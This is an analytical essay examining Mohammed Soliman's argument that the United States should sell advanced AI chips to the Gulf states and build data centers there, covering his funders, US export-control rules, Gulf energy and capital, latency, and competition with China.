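# Mohammed Soliman's case for bringing the Gulf states into the US AI stack

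## Who Soliman is, and the dispute over selling AI chips to the Gulf

Mohammed Soliman, a Washington analyst of technology and the Middle East, argues that the United States should sell advanced AI chips to the Gulf states and work with them to build data centers in the region. He reasons that the Gulf has energy and capital that American AI companies need, and that China will supply the region if Washington turns it away. He has not changed his view since Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in March 2026.

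Soliman (2025) makes the case most fully in *From Crude to Compute*, a report dated December 10, 2025. It covers all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. He wants Washington to designate them "trusted AI allies", sign a formal AI agreement with them, license chip exports faster and give Gulf state funds a quicker path through the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. He writes that the United States must also expand its own power supply, because relying on foreign partners alone would carry "unacceptable strategic risk".

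His opponents would rather keep the most powerful data centers in the United States and its older allies. One such proposal names Canada, Norway, Finland and Australia. Soliman replies that those countries cannot meet the demand by themselves, and that their ties with Washington are strong enough to survive some of the work going elsewhere.

### His work and its funders

Soliman studied engineering at the Egyptian Aviation Academy, worked in Cairo as an engineer and consultant, and later earned a master's degree at Georgetown University. The Middle East Institute (MEI), a Washington think tank, lists him as a senior fellow. He also holds fellowships at the Foreign Policy Research Institute and at Third Way, a center-left think tank. Polity Press published his book, *West Asia: A New American Grand Strategy in the Middle East*, in January 2026.

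In April 2024, the Middle East Institute (MEI) listed Soliman as director of its Strategic Technologies and Cyber Security Program when he moderated its webinar *The Current Cyber Threat Landscape of the Middle East* (2024). By May 2025, the hosts of MEI's podcast Middle East Focus were introducing him as a senior fellow, in the episode *AI, Tech, and the Future of US-Gulf Relations*, and his current MEI biography does not mention the directorship. He still has a leading role in the institute's work on AI in the Gulf, which MEI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) credits him and Daniel Benaim, an associate fellow, with leading.

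Soliman is also a director at McLarty Associates, an advisory firm founded by Thomas "Mack" McLarty, once Bill Clinton's White House chief of staff, according to The National Interest's *The Man Whispering the Middle East's Future into Washington's Ear*. AGSI's *Mohammed Soliman* describes his work there as advising investors and companies on strategy and policy in technology, AI, finance and energy. McLarty Associates' *Mohammed Soliman*, an older page from when he was a manager there, describes it as drawing up market-entry strategies, finding investment opportunities and helping clients in the Middle East and North Africa through political and regulatory questions. Companies with that kind of business can gain or lose from the policies he writes about.

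The December 2025 report acknowledges support from the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. On the day it came out, Soliman was at a lunch for eight Washington researchers who were visiting the UAE to study its AI plans. The lunch's host, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, wrote in *DC Think Tank Delegation Visit Highlights U.A.E.'s Ambitious AI and Tech Vision* that the UAE embassy sponsored the trip. The group also included people from the American Enterprise Institute, the Stimson Center and the Council on Foreign Relations.

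MEI takes money from Gulf governments and publishes the amounts. The Middle East Institute's *2024 Contributors* (2025) puts the UAE embassy first, at $1,775,000, and the Qatari embassy second, at $770,000. Aramco Americas, an arm of the Saudi state oil company, gave $200,000, and the Saudi embassy gave $50,000. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company and one of the two main Gulf buyers of American chips, gave $25,000. Together, the embassies of the six GCC states contributed $2.65 million, about 30 percent of the $8.69 million in revenue that the Middle East Institute's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Report* (2026) shows for that year. For the first nine months of 2025, the Middle East Institute's *2025 Contributors* (2025) lists $1,312,500 from the UAE embassy and $1,000,000 from the Qatari embassy, and does not list G42.

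The Middle East Institute's (MEI's) stated policy is that donors have no influence over its research or recommendations, its scholars speak only for themselves, and the institute takes no positions. MEI also bars staff from any activity that would require them to register as foreign agents, and each year they must disclose to it any outside work, including consulting, that could pose a conflict of interest. Readers should know about these ties, but they aren't evidence of why Soliman holds his views, and who funds MEI has no bearing on whether Gulf electricity is plentiful or Chinese chips are scarce.

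### The AI stack, and why chips are the lever

Soliman often writes about the "AI stack", a term he traces to India Stack, India's shared framework for digital identity, payments and data. The AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, each resting on the one below. The bottom layer is energy. A large AI data center uses as much electricity as a city and needs it around the clock. The next layer is the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out the calculations. Data centers house thousands of them and supply the cooling and fast connections that let them work as one machine. Cloud software then divides the machine's capacity among customers, who may be in another country. Models such as ChatGPT or Claude run on the cloud, and the applications that a hospital, bank or ministry uses run on the models.

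These buildings are used to train and run AI models. Training a model takes large numbers of the best chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference. Soliman wants the Gulf to do both, and he particularly emphasizes inference for customers in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

The Gulf states can provide the bottom layer, and their sovereign wealth funds can pay for most of the others. But they cannot make the chips, and a data center is of little use without them. The American company Nvidia designs the most advanced ones, and developers have built much of their work on its software, CUDA, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. In a later report, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, Soliman (2026) calls computing power both "hierarchical and scarce". Every modern state needs electricity, but having it confers no special advantage,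 whereas only a few states can assemble large numbers of the newest chips.

Washington has leverage because American export law follows the chips abroad, so the Commerce Department can decide who gets them, how many, and on what terms. Each new generation of chips partly renews that leverage, since buyers who want to keep up must soon come back for more. But it lasts only while no one else can supply what they need. In December 2025, Soliman estimated that China could not yet produce and deploy advanced chips abroad at the scale of gigawatts, and that it might close the gap "in a few years". He therefore thinks the United States should use its lead quickly. Someone who expected the lead to last could instead favor holding out for stricter terms.

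### From licenses to quotas

The Gulf states' trouble buying chips began as a side effect of US policy toward China. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese buyers could still potentially get them through a third country. During 2023 the US government also began requiring licenses for some sales to the Middle East.

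Soliman (2023) wrote about those early requirements on October 11 of that year in *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf*. He noted that the department had denied imposing a ban, but that its rules appeared to keep Saudi Arabia and the UAE from getting the Nvidia and AMD chips they wanted. He did not call for repeal. He observed that Washington and the Gulf monarchies had long pursued conflicting aims on some matters without harming their security ties, and that they could do so again. But he warned that if Gulf leaders came to believe that American officials meant to deny them chips for good, they might seek "partial technological decoupling from the US". He was thus making a milder form of the claim that refusal helps China well before the 2025 deals, and the remedy he proposed then was careful diplomacy.

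Two weeks later the general rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It relied on Country Groups, the categories BIS uses to decide whether a sale to a given country needs a license. According to a legal summary, JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the new license requirement covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion to China, except for countries that also belonged to the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4 and in neither of the trusted groups. Exporters could still sell to them, but only after applying to BIS, with no assurance of when it would answer or whether it would approve the sale.

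In January 2025, with less than a week left in office, the Biden administration replaced this case-by-case approach with a worldwide one, the AI Diffusion Rule. Pasquali (2025), in *Tighter US chip rules offer challenges and opportunities*, described its three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan, could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other states that Washington regards as security threats were barred from buying them. Nearly all other countries, including all six GCC states, were in a middle tier with a quota. Halligan (2025), in *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf*, put the middle tier at around 150 countries.

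The rule set the quota at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for 2025 through 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A middle-tier country could therefore import roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over the three years.

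There were several ways to exceed the cap. Small orders for harmless purposes, such as medical research, did not count toward it. A government could negotiate a larger quota by aligning its export controls and cybersecurity practices with Washington's, and a local company such as G42 could apply for a status that allowed it a set number of chips beyond the national cap. American cloud companies could exceed it by the most. Once BIS had approved them, they could build in the middle tier as long as they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country. An operator with a million H100-class chips could thus have put 70,000 in the UAE, more than the UAE's entire quota.

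Observers disagreed at the time about how bad the rule was for the region. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Pasquali that it turned an existing bargain, Microsoft's agreement with G42, into a general framework, but said Washington could use the same leverage to extract geopolitical concessions. Microsoft, which had a commercial stake because it sells cloud services in middle-tier countries, wanted the rule changed. Its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that quotas would push those countries toward Chinese suppliers, as had happened with 5G equipment. According to Halligan, he called that outcome a "gift" to China's AI sector.

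Soliman's first recorded comments were more restrained than Smith's. On January 14, the day after the rule's release, he told Pasquali that the White House wanted to protect American supremacy in AI computing and keep China "in the technological rearview mirror". He said the rule's success would depend on whether Washington fully enforced its limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, and on how hard the industry fought a rule that might devastate its access to foreign markets. These were doubts about whether the rule would work rather than complaints on the Gulf's behalf.

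In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped the scheme. The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it formally, though an article in War on the Rocks describes the department as having "rescinded" it and issued interim guidance while it worked on a replacement. The older license requirement for the Gulf remained in force throughout, so when the quotas ended, Gulf buyers went back to needing approvals one at a time, now from an administration that was keen to grant them.

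Soliman's later descriptions of the rule remain fairly neutral. In December 2025 he wrote that it had "imposed strict export controls" aimed at adversaries and that policy had since moved from containment to "strategic diffusion". In February 2026 he presented it as part of a wider effort to limit China's access to chips. He objects to what such controls might do in the future, and argued in December that overly strict ones would delay data centers that both sides want finished soon.

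### The deals of 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that same May. The trip produced agreements on chip sales, cloud services and data centers. In return, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs, the Gulf states promised to invest tens of billions of dollars in AI in the United States. The main party in Saudi Arabia was HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had launched just before Trump landed. It signed partnerships with Nvidia, Qualcomm and Amazon's cloud division. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments agreed on a data center campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts. The first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco.

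The chips came more slowly than the announcements. BIS approved a first batch of exports to the UAE in October 2025, after the Emiratis had confirmed their matching investment in the United States. On November 19, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42 and HUMAIN themselves. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, writes that the decision "enables both companies to purchase up to 35,000 Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Blackwell is Nvidia's generation after the H100. The wording leaves unclear whether each company may buy 35,000 chips or the two must share them, though his later reference to "the initial sale of 35,000 chips" fits a shared total better. He calls the quantity modest, since by his figures a single gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips. He cares more about the precedent, because much larger orders can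 follow the same legal route.

Soliman treats the May agreements and the November authorization as parts of one policy, which he calls "Compute Diplomacy", in which access to American chips draws the Gulf into the American technology system. He contrasts it with the older bargain of oil for security, which tied the United States to defending particular wells and sea lanes. He argues that the new bargain, "compute-for-alignment", creates shared technical standards and interests without a comparable defense commitment. That label is his own interpretation, and it makes several separate transactions look more settled than they were. Washington attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the November sales without publishing them, and Soliman himself complains of the resulting vagueness. When Broadband Breakfast reported that the UAE chip deal was moving slowly and that G42 had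 yet to receive any chips, he answered that the bigger problem was uncertainty in American policy.

Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements, set a timetable between approval and delivery, and turn the two authorizations into a "plug-and-play" framework that other countries could join. His proposal is closer to the Diffusion Rule than the break of May 2025 might suggest, because the Biden administration also wanted standard terms that foreign buyers could read in advance. Soliman would keep standard terms but drop the national quota, so his proposal depends mainly on the judgments that computing power in the Gulf strengthens the United States and that the safeguards can hold at any volume.

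## Whether Gulf energy and money add to American computing power

Soliman's case that Gulf data centers would strengthen the United States runs through *From Crude to Compute* and the primer he published in February 2026. He doesn't lay it out as a formal argument, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computing power is scarce, and countries that control it gain economic and military strength.
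2. A shortage of electricity increasingly limits how much of it the United States can build.
3. The Gulf has cheap energy, state funds ready to invest, and a position close to users in Asia and Africa.
4. Data centers in the Gulf that run on American chips therefore extend American capacity.

### Compute as the new oil

In the primer, Soliman likens computing power to oil because both are inputs to almost everything a modern economy or army does. He thinks a country short of chips, money, electricity or engineers can't compete seriously. The slogan "Compute Is the New Oil" is the title of a Foreign Affairs essay by his MEI colleague Daniel Benaim.

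Soliman drops the comparison partway through the primer. He first calls computing power scarce, but later writes that it is "not a scarce, singular asset" in the way oil infrastructure was, because operators can copy work from one site to another. The two statements are consistent if he means that the best chips are scarce worldwide but no single site is irreplaceable. But that also makes the Gulf easier to replace, since work that could move out of Abu Dhabi in a crisis could have gone to Texas or Alberta in the first place, if those places had enough electricity.

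*If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, points to another difference. No one region can capture computing power as the Gulf captured oil, because computing depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers.

### Energy

Soliman predicts that energy, rather than chips, will be "the true constraint on AI". He cites a December 2024 estimate that data centers use 4.4 percent of American electricity and projections that they could use 12 percent by 2028. In the December 2025 report, he puts US generating capacity at about 1,250 gigawatts and expects it to grow by 400 to 600 gigawatts by 2040. China added more than 210 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2025, though solar panels produce only a fraction of their rated output over a full day.

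There is good evidence that American data centers are getting harder to build. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, cites a Carnegie Mellon University estimate that data centers may raise electricity prices by 8 percent nationally and by as much as 25 percent where they are most concentrated. Local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth tens of billions of dollars. Gulf governments face no such resistance, partly because they subsidize household electricity and partly because political protest there is rare.

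The Gulf's advantage in electricity prices is smaller than it first looks. Oxford Economics puts industrial electricity in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fifth to a seventh of the average British tariff. But British power is unusually expensive, and the rival sites in Soliman's argument are mostly in North America. Heat also reduces the saving. Alexander reports that Gulf data centers use an average of 1.8 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, against 1.54 worldwide, so the same computing takes about 17 percent more power.

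Cheap power also matters less to the total cost than one might expect. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so saving 3 cents on each would be worth about $260 million a year. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, puts the cost of building a data center of that size at $30 billion to $50 billion, which makes the annual saving less than 1 percent of the construction cost. Opening a site a year earlier is likely to be worth far more to an AI company than a year of cheaper power.

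Speed is therefore the better argument for the Gulf. Alexander writes that major energy projects there can go from idea to operation within a few years, much faster than in the United States. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, broke ground on a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with a 19-gigawatt-hour battery, enough to supply one gigawatt for 19 hours. Masdar plans to finish it in 2027, and most of its output will now power data centers rather than produce hydrogen and ammonia for export.

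But while the Gulf has abundant fuel and land, it has no idle power stations. Soliman says the six states generated 755.9 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 86 gigawatts. He counts 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, which would use 9 to 12 percent of that output if it ran all year. The share would be larger in the UAE, where the full Abu Dhabi campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Water is another limit. Saudi data centers used 15 billion liters in a year, according to the primer, and desalinating more would take energy.

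### Money

The contribution of Gulf capital is easier to demonstrate. Alexander estimates that the region's sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, and that $313 billion flowed out of the six states in 2024. American AI companies want the money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected on ethical grounds to working with undemocratic countries on AI, but told staff in a 2025 memo that without Middle Eastern capital it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". The Qatari state fund and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, later invested in Anthropic.

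The sums the Gulf is investing are large even by the industry's standards, but they don't dwarf what American companies spend. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, about twice the Gulf's total capital outflow in 2024. The Gulf funds also have many other uses for their money.

More awkwardly for Soliman, Gulf investors can put their money into data centers outside the Gulf. MGX and Kuwait's state fund joined the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity. Damac, a Dubai developer, has committed at least $20 billion to data centers in the United States. A country can take this money without sending any chips to the Gulf. The link between the money and the chips is political, because Gulf governments expect chips in return for investing. That may be a good reason to sell them some, but it doesn't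 show a physical need to build in Abu Dhabi.

### Distance to users

Soliman's geographic argument concerns latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh* (Soliman, 2025) had already described the Gulf as a potential back end for AI in Asia and Africa. In May 2026 he compared distances to Mumbai, roughly 2,000 kilometers from the Gulf and about 13,000 from Virginia, and gave round-trip times of 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the US East Coast.

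Physics supports these figures. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The shortest possible round trip through such fiber is twice the distance divided by that speed:

- Gulf to Mumbai: 2 × 2,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.020 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.
- Virginia to Mumbai: 2 × 13,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.130 seconds, or 130 milliseconds.

Real cables take detours and pass through equipment that adds delay, so Soliman's ranges are about what one would expect. The delay from Virginia can't fall below 130 milliseconds over ordinary fiber. Hollow-core fiber and laser links between satellites carry light at close to its speed in a vacuum, but the delay would still be at least about 87 milliseconds.

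Many users might not notice the extra latency. Latency makes no difference to training, as Alexander points out, though it matters for live translation, video games and guiding vehicles. A chatbot often takes seconds to write an answer, and an AI agent may work for hours, so an extra tenth of a second is trivial. The consultancy Strategy& estimates that about half of inference uses can tolerate delays above 250 milliseconds. It presents this as an advantage for the Gulf, which could serve such users from far away, but the same tolerance would let data centers in Virginia serve users in Mumbai.

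Soliman also overreaches when he says that no data center in Frankfurt can serve the Eastern Mediterranean quickly enough. Frankfurt is about 2,900 kilometers from Cairo, which gives a minimum round trip of 29 milliseconds, only 9 milliseconds more than between the Gulf and Mumbai. For Indian users, the Gulf's obvious rival is a data center in India, where G42 itself has announced a supercomputer with the American chipmaker Cerebras. The Gulf's location is an advantage for some services in some markets, but it does little to justify building gigawatts of data centers there.

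### From chips to gigawatts

In his Middle East Institute memo of January 2026, Soliman gives a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. At that ratio, the 35,000 chips that Washington authorized would need 70 megawatts. Others put the figure at roughly 100 megawatts, and cooling could account for the difference. Soliman's ratio allows 2 kilowatts per chip, about what a chip of this generation draws along with its share of the server. A building that used another 40 percent for cooling and other overheads would need 98 megawatts.

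Either way, the sale is tiny compared with the plans. The table applies his ratio to the main projects. Future chips will probably each draw more power, so the later totals may be too high.

| Project | Power (gigawatts) | Chips needed | Multiple of the 35,000 authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips authorized in November 2025 | 0.07 | 35,000 | 1 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 0.2 | 100,000 | 3 |
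| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 | 500,000 | 14 |
| HUMAIN's target for 2030 | 1.9 | 950,000 | 27 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, complete | 5 | 2.5 million | 71 |
| HUMAIN's target for 2034 | 6.6 | 3.3 million | 94 |

Little of this is running yet. Alexander cites an industry count of around 1 gigawatt of data centers installed or under construction across the region at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud services. In May 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* announced that work had begun on the Abu Dhabi campus's first gigawatt. On October 26, 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* said the first 200 megawatts were still expected to operate that year. In September 2026, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the government was reworking the plan for the whole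 campus.

HUMAIN received its first Blackwell chips in January 2026. The company says its plan for more than 6 gigawatts is on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The article also reported that HUMAIN was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Soliman's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for 50 to 83 megawatts before any borrowing.

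American sites are much larger. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, by the research group Epoch AI, projects that a single site under construction there will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips by late 2028. The 35,000 Blackwell chips licensed to the Gulf each do about two and a half times as much eight-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they equal less than 2 percent of that site's projected computing power.

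### The 5 to 10 percent forecast

Soliman forecasts that the GCC "could collectively account for 5-10%" of new AI chip deployments worldwide over the next decade, depending on export approvals. He cites estimates that Europe may account for less than 5%. He bases his forecast on the chip deals with Washington, low energy costs, plentiful capital and the commitment of Gulf leaders. These are reasons to expect growth, but he shows no calculation that turns them into a percentage.

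His other figures point to the bottom of the range or below it. According to the primer, the world will try to bring 200 to 300 gigawatts of AI capacity online over five years. The 8 to 10 gigawatts that the Gulf states plan would be about 3 to 5 percent of that, even if they finished everything on time. The primer also projects that data center capacity in the GCC will triple to only 3.3 gigawatts by 2030. That would add about 2.2 gigawatts, or roughly 1 percent of the global figure.

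Soliman's range is possible if the Gulf builds nearly everything it has announced and the rest of the world builds less than he expects. Alexander cites a lower projection from McKinsey, in which global capacity grows from about 44 to 156 gigawatts by 2030, an increase of 112. The full Gulf plans would make up 7 to 9 percent of that increase, and an extra 2.2 gigawatts would make up 2 percent.

### A shared Gulf stack

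Soliman wants the six Gulf states to eventually share one AI system. He proposes that they build national capacity first, led by the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so that no state has to wait for regional agreement. They would then join their power grids more closely, pool their computing in one network and agree on common rules for moving data across borders. A joint investment fund would pay for projects that serve the whole region. For example, he suggests a language model in Arabic and English that the UAE and Saudi Arabia would train in their data centers. Each state would store its own data at home and give the others access.

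The shared grid is the weakest part of the plan. The GCC Interconnection Authority's existing link has a maximum capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what the Abu Dhabi campus alone would need. Soliman says the states use the link to help one another in emergencies, but if data centers used it around the clock, there would be little capacity left for that. He knows the link must grow, and lists extensions under way or planned. But the states could pool computing without moving much electricity, because it is far easier to send a computing job over fiber to wherever there is power.

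He also argues that sharing would save money, because each state could build a third of the data centers it would otherwise need. That works if the states need computing at different times. If they all keep their chips busy day and night, as owners of expensive chips try to do, three states will need about three times as much capacity as one.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, and Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha now each back their own AI company. Soliman answers that rivalry makes all of them build faster, and that Gulf states began to consider joint air defense after the 2025 attack on Doha. Alexander sees logic in his proposal and notes that the states have cooperated in aviation, shipping and petrochemicals, but finds "no sign of a similar AI initiative". Competition may well speed up the national stage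 of Soliman's plan, but it also gives each government a reason to resist the next stage. His main argument could still hold, because the United States could benefit from separate Emirati and Saudi projects even if they never merge.

### The case for building at home

Soliman most directly answers an objection published a week before the May 2025 deals. In the Foreign Policy essay *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Carnegie Endowment fellows Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) deny that the United States needs Gulf energy. They blame the American power shortage largely on regulation and expect companies to find ways to build once officials speed up permits. If that fails, they write, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have abundant energy and are far more reliable.

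They also think a Gulf deal would hurt American AI companies, which are already trying to buy every chip they can find, by sending some of those chips to Gulf companies instead. Selling only to American companies in the Gulf wouldn't solve the problem, because once one of them took the region's cheap energy and capital, its competitors would feel pressure to follow. The industry would then move abroad just as the administration was promising to build it at home.

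They also worry about the governments themselves. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are autocracies with advanced surveillance, close ties to China and a record of spying on Americans. AI could strengthen their surveillance and cyber operations and erode Israel's military advantage in the region. The United States spent half a century trying to escape its dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and the two authors fear that it would create another dependence that could last as long.

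Even so, they would accept a limited deal. American companies could build some data centers with local partners such as G42, but would have to keep their largest and most advanced operations elsewhere. Emirati companies could have enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking and let American officials check how the technology was used. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written after Trump's visit, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) judged the agreements by whether Trump had used American leverage to reduce the risks.

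Soliman replies that Washington can and should do three things at once: build faster in the United States and among its closest allies, develop partnerships with the GCC states, and link the resulting networks, for example by connecting the Gulf to Europe.

This answer is fair on land and electricity, since a power plant in Abu Dhabi doesn't use Norway's land or electricity, but it is weaker on the danger of offshoring. Soliman himself says that in many of the Gulf agreements the host government supplies the capital as an incentive for American cloud companies to build, and his critics expect that incentive to draw projects away from the United States.

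### Whether power or chips run out first

The three tracks also draw on the same supply of chips. Soliman concedes that unless factories make more, a chip sent to the Gulf may be one that Europe or another ally has to go without. His critics would add that American companies may have to go without chips too.

Soliman offers two responses to the chip shortage. The first is that Europe failed to build the computing hub it should have, and the Gulf has taken its place. The second is to expand TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, possibly with a plant in the Gulf. But a chip factory takes years to build and equip, so a new one would not ease the shortage during the years when he most wants the Gulf to build.

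The answer depends on whether the United States runs out of power or chips first. Suppose Nvidia makes 100 chips and American data centers have electricity for only 80. Sending the other 20 to Abu Dhabi puts idle chips to work, and total capacity rises by a quarter. If American data centers can power all 100, sending 20 abroad only changes where they run. Soliman's argument therefore depends much more on his claim that energy is the true constraint than on his claims about Gulf wealth or geography. If chips are the tighter limit, his conclusion doesn't follow.

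The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Alexander calls access to advanced chips the most significant constraint on AI of recent years, but expects the pace of construction to be the main limit on growth in data centers' electricity use. Chip supply is also growing quickly, with Nvidia's chip sales up about 65 percent in 2025 to more than $200 billion. Even at $50,000 each, the 35,000 chips for the Gulf would be worth less than 1 percent of those sales, too little to noticeably reduce the supply for American companies. The full plans require millions of chips, which could reduce it significantly.

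The power shortage has not stopped American construction either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Alexander cites, put American AI capacity at about 15 gigawatts at the start of 2026, three-quarters of the world total, and expected it to reach 50 gigawatts by 2028. If that is right, the United States will find another 35 gigawatts of power, several times what the Gulf plans to build. The Gulf could still help with projects that stall in the United States, but it would only supplement American capacity.

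It also matters who would use the new capacity. Alexander reports that the bilateral agreements require American companies to operate the data centers that house the chips, and Luma AI, an American company that HUMAIN partly owns, plans to move some of its inference to Saudi Arabia. But the Gulf operators need more customers. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) suggests that they look to European AI companies, which want alternatives to American cloud providers. Soliman would count that computing as part of the American system because it runs on American chips. Nvidia would earn money from it, but American labs waiting for computing power would not get any more.

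## Whether chip sales keep China out, and on what conditions

Soliman expects the United States both to gain more computing power in the Gulf and to keep China from becoming the region's main supplier. He made the second point most sharply in *Why the US should build data centers in Dubai and Riyadh*, which Foreign Policy published in July 2025. He wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had already shown a clear preference for American technology by working with American companies and investing in AI infrastructure in the United States. If Washington turned them away out of suspicion, or because they are not democracies, he argued, it would risk "creating a vacuum that China will be quick to fill".

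In the December 2025 report, Soliman says China is exporting its own AI stack through the Digital Silk Road, its program of building digital infrastructure abroad. He puts Huawei's Ascend 910C chip two to three years behind the best American ones, and says Huawei is courting smaller markets in the Middle East and Southeast Asia where buyers want low prices. He cites a news agency report that Malaysia was the first country outside China to deploy Ascend servers nationally, together with a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He fears that China will eventually mass-produce "good enough" chips and flood the world with them. But China can't yet equip gigawatt-scale sites abroad, and he thinks this gives Washington a few years "to lock the Gulf into its AI ecosystem".

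### How fast China could move in

If China can't yet supply the chips, it can't quickly fill a vacuum left by the United States, at least not at the scale of gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who oppose moving American AI to the Gulf, draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. They write that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, so Beijing has no significantly better offer to make and Washington can "drive a hard bargain". Soliman's remark about the Gulf's preferences also supports their case, since buyers who strongly prefer American chips will accept more conditions to get them.

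In the primer, Soliman writes that the Gulf states could pursue AI without Washington, on a "longer, more complex pathway involving Beijing". That suggests a more plausible version of his warning, in which China replaces the US slowly. Suppose China needs four years before it can export chips in bulk. If Washington spends one of those years negotiating, Gulf governments lose time but have no better supplier. But if they conclude that Washington will never sell, they can use the four years to train engineers on Huawei's software and arrange contracts. This is a good argument against a lasting refusal, which Soliman was already warning about in 2023, but it gives Washington much less reason to hurry or accept weak terms.

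The risk that buyers turn to Huawei also depends on the size of the order. Huawei could supply a few thousand chips for a ministry or a bank long before it could equip a data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The risk is therefore more immediate for modest cloud and inference contracts than for the giant data centers that Soliman and his critics mostly argue about.

It is also unclear how long American chips would lock the Gulf in. Chips age quickly, as Soliman mentions in his January 2026 memo, so Gulf buyers could choose a new supplier every few years, though their reliance on Nvidia's software would make switching harder. The region's phone networks are a mixed precedent. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia used Chinese technology in their 5G networks, which worried Washington, but this did not stop them from signing AI deals with American companies a few years later.

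### What Chinese companies already supply

Huawei opened a data center in Riyadh in September 2023, two years before Washington authorized the sale of Blackwell chips to HUMAIN. American rules may have helped Huawei find customers. According to War on the Rocks, new disclosures and reviews made American cloud services slower for Gulf customers to buy, while Huawei offered local hosting and a clear route to a contract. This is a small example of the vacuum Soliman describes, although it shows only that customers had a reason to switch, not that many did.

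In September 2026 Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic AI model, according to Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). HUMAIN had received its first Blackwell chips months earlier, so American hardware had not kept Chinese companies out of the layers of the AI stack that run on it. Developers can adapt a Chinese model to run on Nvidia's chips. Selling chips to the Gulf can keep Huawei's processors out of a particular data center, but it won't by itself keep out Chinese models, cloud customers or contractors.

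Neither the Riyadh data center nor the MiniMax deal shows that China can deliver the hundreds of thousands of chips that the largest Gulf projects would require.

### What he asks of Washington

Soliman wants the GCC states to have "trusted AI allies" status and a formal compact so that American decisions on chips are quick and predictable. But he also accepts that the United States assesses trust country by country, and that each Gulf state must meet American security standards by itself. Giving all six the same status therefore looks premature.

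His most detailed request concerns the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks and plays no part in licensing chip exports. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand get some exemptions from its rules, but Gulf funds don't. The funds can reduce scrutiny by taking passive stakes of less than 10 percent. Soliman wants CFIUS to set deadlines for its decisions on trusted allies and to clear some categories of investment in advance, including chip plants, data centers and AI research partnerships.

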